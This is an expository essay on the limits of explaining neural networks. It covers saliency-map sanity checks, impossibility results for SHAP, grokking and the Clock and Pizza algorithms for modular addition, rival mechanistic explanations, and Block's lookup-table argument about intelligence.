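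In their example of the first situation, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots, and a network trained to detect skin cancer learned to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the pictures didn't show, so even the best possible predictor for those pictures would have used the marks. Retraining the network from another starting point wouldn't help. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a good model may exist among the equally accurate ones, but which one training produces depends on choices that nobody considers important.

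D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices. On the standard ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the normal pictures barely predicted which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

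The networks also disagreed more on unusual pictures. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of objects. Part of the difference comes from lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

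The problem also affected medical systems intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Versions of a network that classifies skin conditions differed in how well they did on some skin types, but the researchers call this result exploratory.

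Attri and Guth found that networks trained on true labels make similar predictions for ordinary test pictures. That fits these results, because the switches in the tenant's log also look interchangeable until somebody moves only one of them. In Lipton's example, if all the orange objects in a dataset of photographs are basketballs, a classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will do well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

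### Maps that look convincing

For image networks, attribution methods usually produce a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the output. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redraws the saliency map each time. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. The second test, inspired by the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, compares maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps are the same, they can't explain how pictures relate to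 their labels.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the ReLU units, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the network was entirely random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

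Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, *integrated gradients*, adds up gradients along the path from a baseline picture to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two pictures. With random parameters, both still showed a recognizable bird, but the pattern of positive and negative credit was unrelated to the original. The bird stayed recognizable because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the black pixels have a value of 0 and get no credit from any network, so the digit's shape always shows.

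*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the outcome of these sanity checks varies with how one randomizes the network's parameters. It also suggests that randomizing may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, so some of the change in a saliency map may come from that noise.

Passing the parameter test shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, though researchers sometimes conclude more. A program that used the parameters to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image transformer designed to make its decisions easier to trace. HiT's maps changed a lot when its parameters were randomized, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses.

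### The same attribution for opposite behavior

A bank customer who wants a loan may ask whether a higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to answer such questions any better than a coin flip.

The proof relies on two properties these methods share. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

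One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the customer's value x = 1. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Compare these two models:

- f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- f(x) = 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − ½) rises to 2 at x = ½, then falls to 1 at x = 1.

The feature has an attribution of 1 in both models. Near x = 1, raising the feature increases the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the customer can't tell from the attribution what to do.

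Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens in general. For any behavior near the input and any attribution value, some model has both, provided that the baseline lies outside that neighborhood and the family of models is rich enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Suppose a user decides from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Her worst-case chance of being right about the rising models and her worst-case chance of being right about the falling ones add up to at most 1, and she could also reach 1 by ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin.

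The worst case over every possible model might not reflect the networks people actually train, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time to measure its actual effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, both at predicting the direction of a feature's effect and at identifying which features had a large effect. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

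Shapley values still divide a difference correctly, and for linear models they also show what would happen if a feature changed. The error is to treat a feature's share of the difference as an answer to the first question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. The XOR example shows why that doesn't follow in general, though it doesn't show that the study's conclusion was false.

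Their remedy is the tenant's method of running the model on altered inputs, repeated many times. Suppose they are testing whether 10 pixels where a watermark appears affect a network's output, and the output can't change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method works only for specific questions about a few features.

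### Whether explanations are worth the trouble

Some people who build these systems doubt that explanations are worth pursuing. One, whose job includes work on explainable models, suggests that almost every problem where machine learning is desirable may have no explanation worth the effort, either from a person or an algorithm.

The main reason is complexity. Physicists can give an outsider a pleasant story about why they believe in the Higgs boson that explains little, or an honest explanation that takes years of study. A model's recommendation that a bank lend a customer at most $14,200 may be just as hard to explain, because hundreds of billions of parameters contribute to the figure. Other problems, such as identifying which bacterium caused a blotch on a dental scan, are simple enough to understand but too dull for anyone to spend months on. People also differ in which explanations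 they find convincing.

This is a good argument against demanding a full account of how a large model works, but many practical questions need much less. The customer may only want to know whether paying off a debt would raise her limit, and the bank can find out by running the model again without the debt. The pneumonia researchers learned something important from a single rule. The skeptic could fairly reply that asthma was easy to spot because it was one of 46 features with familiar names, while a picture has thousands of pixels that mean nothing by themselves.

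The same skeptic argues that explanations usually reduce accuracy, since they take up time and computing power that could have gone into a better model. In the skeptic's thought experiment, two clusters of proteins show up in microscope images of cancer cells. Cluster A looks harmless but identifies cancer with an AUC of 0.99. Cluster B looks ugly and dangerous, and its AUC is 0.989. They appear together on 99.9999% of the cancer cells that the system correctly identifies. An attribution method gives A 51% of the credit and B 49%, and a doctor objects that B should count for more. Changing the model to give B more weight would make it slightly less accurate. The skeptic argues that anyone who wouldn't accept that loss shouldn't accept an unknown loss of accuracy for the sake of explanations in general.

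A reader replied that the model in this story is already explainable, because its makers can name the cluster it relies on and show that this cluster predicts cancer slightly better than the other. The doctor has an explanation but dislikes it. This seems right, so the example is about whether to overrule good evidence because it looks wrong.

But the 51% and 49% deserve less weight than either side gives them. The clusters appear on almost the same cancer cells, so B's lower score must come from healthy ones. For a sign that is either present or absent, a gap of 0.001 in AUC means B appears on about two more healthy cells per thousand than A does. If A rarely appears without B, then a model that looks only for A and a model that requires both clusters will make nearly the same predictions. Yet Shapley values would give A all the credit in the first model and half in the second, if the baseline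 is a cell with neither cluster. The doctor would learn more by seeing what the model predicts for a healthy cell that has only B.

The pneumonia study is also a counterexample to a general trade-off between readability and accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compared five models, and the readable one had the highest AUC, although all five were within 0.015 of one another. This result may not carry over to photographs, where nobody has found a comparably short list of meaningful features.

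Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, calls the world "the ultimate black box". He argues that explanations are tools people make for particular purposes, and that being explainable is no more a property of the universe than being edible is. People can say why a toilet won't flush, but nobody can fully explain why particular strangers were on a crosswalk this morning. Machine learning does well with events of this kind because it can combine huge numbers of weak relationships. He thinks that when a model works and nobody knows how, its success suggests that it has found something true about the world that is too complex to explain.

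He doesn't oppose research on explanations, and he notes that altering a model's inputs can reveal some kinds of bias even if nobody knows where the bias came from. He also concedes that a model may be hard to explain only because nobody has found the explanation yet. But he moves too quickly from "it works" to "it has found something true". The X-ray network worked at two hospitals, but part of what it learned was which hospital took the picture. A complicated model also doesn't have to reflect a complicated world. A network that has memorized random labels for 50,000 photographs is as hard to explain as one that recognizes cats, even though its labels contain no pattern.

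## A network that adds remainders, and rival accounts of how it does so

Nobody can yet give a full step-by-step account of how a network recognizes cats, but researchers have worked out how some much smaller networks do arithmetic. The best-studied task is addition on a clock face. It is 2 o'clock four hours after 10 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Mathematicians call this addition *modulo* 12. Any other positive whole number p can replace 12, giving answers from 0 to p − 1.

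This task is convenient because the target function is known and its table is finite. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Researchers can train a network on some pairs and test it on all the others.

### A perfect fit long before good predictions

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network saw half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted its training pairs almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the other pairs, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps but was nearly perfect after about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

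Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize. But longer training doesn't always help. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized up to 95% of the table and still hadn't generalized when training ended. The wait also grows quickly as the data shrink. For one operation, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made the typical wait 40 to 50% longer.

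Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the input pairs, about 3,830, using all of them at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

The network fit its training data perfectly both at step 1,400, when it had memorized the training pairs, and at step 14,000, when it could add.

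Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or some other form of regularization. The best-known run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay, but it lasted 25 times as long. Power and colleagues also found that random noise during training helps.

The delay also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. So a late jump in accuracy isn't enough to show that a model has discovered an algorithm, and someone has to examine the model's internal workings to find out.

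### Adding angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as angles. For p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 sit around a circle at intervals of 72°. The algorithm adds 3 and 4 by adding their angles, 216° and 288°. The total is 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2. This is correct because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest score. The score is

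cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the inputs and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With a = 3, b = 4, p = 5 and k = 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | a + b − c | Angle, ignoring full turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each one and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

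- cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°. To score an answer c, the network multiplies this cosine by the cosine of c's angle and this sine by the sine of c's angle, then adds the two products. The cosine and sine for each c never change, so the network can store them as weights.

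With p = 113 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are only about 3° apart, and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network separates them more clearly by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

### Testing the account

Nobody programmed the network to do this, and a neat explanation of its parameters could be wrong. Nanda and colleagues supported their explanation with several kinds of evidence.

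If the network turns numbers into cosines and sines at a few frequencies, as this account holds, the values it stores for the inputs 0 to 112 should form a few regular waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that produce the scores should also consist of cosines and sines at those five frequencies, and they did, except for a part that made up under 0.55% of their total size. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million scores, 113 for each pair of inputs.

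Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's answers depend on these five waves. They removed parts of the computation and measured the network's *loss*, a kind of error that also counts low confidence in the right answer. Removing any of the five waves from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70%.

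The third kind of evidence tracks the change from memorizing to adding. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five waves from the scores at earlier stages of training and measured the loss on the *training* pairs. A network that has memorized those pairs shouldn't need the waves. Up to step 1,400, deleting them made little difference. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, deleting them raised the loss more and more, although the loss with the waves left in hardly changed on either the training or the test pairs. The network was gradually replacing its memorized answers with the algorithm, even for pairs it already got right.

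Test accuracy jumped only after that, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay completed the gradual change by removing what was left of the memorized answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from these leftovers had been drowning out the general algorithm.

Computing these measures requires already knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come.

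### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some add differently. The method of adding angles, which they call the *Clock* algorithm, requires multiplying numbers computed from a by numbers computed from b. An ordinary transformer can do this with its *attention* mechanism, which sets how much information the network takes from each part of the input. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant in one network, which made multiplication much harder.

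That network also arranged the numbers in circles, but instead of adding angles, it took the midpoint between the two inputs' points. For p = 5, three of the pairs that add up to 2 are:

- 1 and 1, both at 72°. The midpoint is the point itself, at 72° and a distance of 1 from the center.
- 0 and 2, at 0° and 144°. The midpoint is at 72° and a distance of 0.31.
- 3 and 4, at 216° and 288°. The midpoint is at 252° and a distance of 0.81.

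The directions 72° and 252° are opposite, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the center. Every possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this the *Pizza* algorithm. It needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

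The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center. The right answer scores 1 for all three pairs with the Clock algorithm, but 1, 0.31 and 0.81 with the Pizza algorithm. A Pizza network should therefore score the right answer lower when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The network with fixed attention showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

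The Clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the same scores, even though the network wasn't using it. So a formula can fit a network's behavior fairly well and be wrong about the mechanism. The circles in the weights don't show which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms start from them. Nanda and colleagues' network had ordinary attention, like the one in which Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm, and the Clock formula accounted for well over 75% of the variation in its scores.

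Testing a network on unseen pairs was enough to show whether it had memorized answers or learned to add. But even a perfect score on all 3,481 possible pairs doesn't show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because both methods can achieve that score. Which one a network learns depends on details of its design. Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the two as they changed the network's width or the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

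### Addition in language models

Language models receive numbers as strings of digits, so they have to handle carrying when they add. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions. The task does differ by position. In 57 + 68, the last digit of the sum depends only on 7 and 8, while the digit before it depends on 5, 6 and whether there was a carry. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) adds that particular parts of the attention mechanism performed functions similar to steps in human-designed algorithms.

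Quirke and Barez studied transformers that had learned only to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark made a broader claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper among the evidence that networks don't store every concept in the simplest, linear form. But tracing arithmetic through a large model is much harder than through a single layer. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and bigger mechanisms, and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyze.

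### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

To scale up this work, researchers need a general test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. One popular test swaps parts of the network's internal state between two runs.

Suppose a network looks at two pairs of shapes and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on one input where both pairs match, which gives the answer yes, and on another where the left pair doesn't match. She then copies the part of the second run's internal state that supposedly holds the result for the left pair into the first run, and lets that run finish. If the account is right, the answer changes to no. The algorithm's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

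The result for the left pair may be spread over many units, so she also needs a *map*, which rewrites the network's internal numbers in new coordinates. She swaps some of the new coordinates and then converts everything back. Most researchers use linear maps, which in effect turn the axes, but the definition of the test doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit the test is worthless, because every algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network that solves it under some map. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions. Different inputs must leave different internal states in every layer, and every layer must have, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. The network must also have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

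The reason is that a map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces a different internal state, so the map can look up which input a state came from and what the algorithm would calculate for that input. After a swap, the map can return whatever state makes the network give the predicted answer, so the algorithm is in the map instead of the network.

This applies the original argument from perfect fit to explanations. The data are now a list of swaps and predicted answers, and the map is the model that fits them. Such a map fits whether or not the network follows the algorithm, just as the hand-built network fits any labels.

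The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to test what could be found in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Bob passed the salt to", where the right continuation is Ann. The algorithm first checks the order of the names, then picks one. When the maps were themselves neural networks, the algorithm matched models of every size with a score of 100%, even though the models were untrained, with random parameters.

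An untrained model can't do the task, so this match can't describe how the model does it. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment shows that the test can also go wrong in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Learning a map didn't always work. In the task with two matching pairs, one algorithm that began by copying the first shape scored only about 50% with every kind of map, although the shape's identity seemed to be present in the network's internal state. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. So even if a perfect map exists, training may not find it, just as training may not find a network that computes a parity rule even if one exists.

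### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a strict method can leave many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible *circuit*, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

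They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, which is often ambiguous. For example, a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ could stand for "at least one input is 1" if every output above 0.5 counts as yes, or "both inputs are 1" if only outputs above 1.5 do. The other units ruled out some interpretations, but an average of about 536 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

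Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly. A working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit, and two separate circuits may both work because the network contains a spare. But neither extra connections nor spare circuits account for hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit.

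As the network's hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to large language models, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

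Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that two teams analyzed the same network on the same task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. One of the accounts comes from *A Toy Model of Universality*.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as people can use it to predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The comparison is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to repair a network. If two accounts put the same algorithm in different units, she will look in different places depending on which one she follows, even if both correctly predict every answer.

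### Narrowing the choice

The most direct way to address the problem Sutter and colleagues raised is to limit the map. When they allowed only linear maps, the algorithm matched the largest language model poorly early in training and almost perfectly only at the end. The score roughly followed the model's ability, as it should if the test measures what the model does. But a linear map will miss any intermediate result that a network stores in a nonlinear form, and there is no accepted principle for how complicated a map may be. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves.

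A less rigid approach counts the map as part of the explanation and reports its size. A three-step algorithm that needs a huge map, like the one-parameter elephant, isn't a simple explanation. Researchers have used description length this way for probes, which have the same problem. In the experiments with names, only large maps matched the untrained model, but by the end of training much smaller ones were enough.

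Testing the map on new inputs also helps, if they differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names hadn't appeared in the training sentences.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can decide between rival explanations. In their experiments it never singled out one explanation, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different one because it uses one more unit. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes several kinds of simplicity, such as the number of things an explanation mentions and the number of bits needed to write it down. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

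Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest combining simplicity with accuracy. They call an explanation *hard to vary* if no small change improves its balance of the two. If someone adds to the Clock account that the network handles 17 + 30 in a special way, the account gets longer but fits no better, so the addition should go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such additions to epicycles. This test is good for removing unnecessary parts from one explanation, but it doesn't always show which of two explanations is better, because two very different explanations can both be hard to vary. Their other main criterion is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written.

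In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions that something must meet to count as an explanation of a network's mechanism. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that are really in the network, follow the chain of causes without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

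They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. The Clock account of a Pizza network can be behaviorally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

This is the right distinction, but it doesn't solve the problem of maps. To check whether a step of an algorithm matches the numbers in a layer, someone has to decide which numbers stand for which step, and that decision is a map. The definition also assumes each network has one ideal explanation to be faithful to, which Méloux and colleagues' results call into question.

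The account of addition modulo 113 holds up fairly well against these objections. Its map is linear and small, since only ten combinations of the network's 512 hidden units carry the cosines and sines to the output. It also passes a test that the complicated maps failed, because the same five waves did almost nothing at step 1,400, when the network already fitted its training data perfectly but couldn't add.

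An explanation's use determines how detailed it needs to be, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue. Someone who only wants to know which answer a trained network will give for 57 + 80 modulo 113 can add the numbers herself. To predict how confident the network will be, she has to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

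## A lookup table that could hold a conversation

The network that learned addition modulo 113 can answer 12,769 questions, one for each pair of numbers. A stored list of the answers would do equally well, because there are no other pairs to test it on. Most of the problems with perfect fits so far have come from new inputs. If the dataset already contains every possible input, those problems disappear, and the remaining question is whether it matters how a system produces its answers.

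The philosopher Ned Block asked this question about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block thought human judges were a poor standard. ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines, looked for key words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them. It had no intelligence, but its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style.

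So Block dropped the judge and considered a stronger view, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant being able to think or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

He then described a machine that has this capacity. A team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour, imitating one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, to keep the replies consistent. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the three sentences so far and prints its fourth.

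The machine replies sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view he calls *psychologism*. His argument rules out only some processes, and he doesn't require the process to be human. If we met Martians who traded with us, made films we enjoyed and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

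The same method would work for a robot. If its camera takes pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures can occur in an hour, and the programmers could store a suitable movement for each.

### The size of the table

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^320 conversations.

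Block also describes a smaller version, which stores one reply to each thing the other person might say. If that person contributes half of the 100 words, the table needs about 10^200 replies. Limiting the person to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, reduces this to about 10^146. Even if each reply took only one atom to store, the programmers would run out of atoms at the person's 28th word.

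Leaving out the gibberish doesn't shrink the table enough either. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations.

He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, it would be enough to point this out, and nobody would need a better definition first. In the same way, if being intelligent *means* being able to reply sensibly, one conceivable exception refutes the definition. (He also speculates that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into something the size of a head.)

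This is a good answer for a philosopher defining a word, but an engineer with a real machine that gives good answers wants to know whether the machine could be a table. She could test it by asking it to add two random numbers of up to 20 digits. There are 10^40 such pairs, so a table with a trillion entries would contain only one in 10^28 of them, and ten correct answers in a row would practically rule out such a table.

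They don't show that the machine has learned the rule for addition, though. There are many possibilities between a table and a general rule. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that the language models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than by memorizing sums or following the rules of arithmetic.

Ordinary conversation is also much more predictable than random numbers. Block suggests combining a relatively small table with tricks like ELIZA's. This hybrid would only have to do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and complain about the test. Success on a wide range of unpredictable questions is therefore good evidence of something better than a table, while an hour of small talk is weak evidence.

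### Where the intelligence might be

Someone could also reply that only behavior counts. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker, people would be as right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as they are with a human, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. On this view, Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside.

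Block answers with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so in effect they play each other. Anyone who watches only one board will think Jones is a genius until they learn how he does it. They then change their minds about Jones without changing what they mean by "genius".

Someone who judges intelligence by behavior alone could object that further testing would expose Jones, because he'd lose if he had to play only one grandmaster, and that the conversation table would fail after an hour. Block replies that people can't go on forever either, and that programmers could in principle make the table last as long as a human life. The objector may insist that people would go on forever if they didn't tire, die or run out of memory. But that is a claim about people's internal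 mechanisms, and Block's point is that such mechanisms matter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. This excludes the table, but Block notes that the amendment is also a condition on the inner process, so accepting it means accepting his main claim.

But he doubts that the amendment goes far enough. He imagines a computer that calculates the motion of every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what she would type. Simulating a year might need no more equipment than simulating an hour, since the computer solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks this machine would be calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy, though he admits that he hasn't given the full argument. This case is less convincing than the table, because every step of the philosopher's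 reasoning has some counterpart in the calculation, whereas the table contains only her replies.

The table's intelligence seems to belong to the people who filled it, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But if programmers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows in using them is its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it.

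The table is unintelligent because all it does is search a list. In a footnote, Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, and it would be just as stupid. The programmers only explain why the list is good. With a trained network, people wrote the training data but not the answers to new questions, so how much credit they deserve for an answer depends on how far it goes beyond what they wrote.

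### A definition that excludes the table

Block wrote that the table lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, and wished he could say more about what this richness is. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, published in April 2026, the philosopher David Freeborn offers something more definite, although his subject is understanding and not intelligence. On his account, a system understands a property of some target, such as the position of Mars, if it meets four conditions:

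- It contains a model of some aspect of the target that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Stable links, which he calls *bridge principles*, connect the model to the target. For Mars, these could be fixed rules that turn a date into the model's input and its output into a position in the sky.
- The system itself can use the model to work out at least approximately correct predictions.

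The second condition relies on Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*. A pattern in data is real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The taxi tariff is a real pattern in a thousand receipts. A lookup table compresses nothing, since it grows with every entry. So Block's machine doesn't understand conversation by this definition, however good its replies are.

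Compression isn't enough either, because a model can compress its data by using the wrong pattern. The network that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray had found a short and useful rule, but the rule wasn't about lungs. Freeborn therefore adds a test, which is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the prediction stays roughly the same. The network fails if its estimate of pneumonia depends on which hospital X-rayed the same lungs. Someone has to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and Freeborn accepts that this decision depends on what they're interested in.

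Understanding comes in degrees on this account. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of Mars for a while by interpolating between his observations. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from his law of gravitation. Gauss went further by treating gravity as a field that spreads evenly in all directions. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the field has to weaken with the square of the distance.

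### A torus, a board game and Mars

Freeborn applied the definition to several small networks. He trained one on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The training data were 262,144 points in space, each labeled with the value of a formula that is zero on the surface and nonzero everywhere else. The data included no explicit information about holes. The network had 4,481 parameters, fewer than one for every 50 points. After training, the surface on which its output was zero had one hole.

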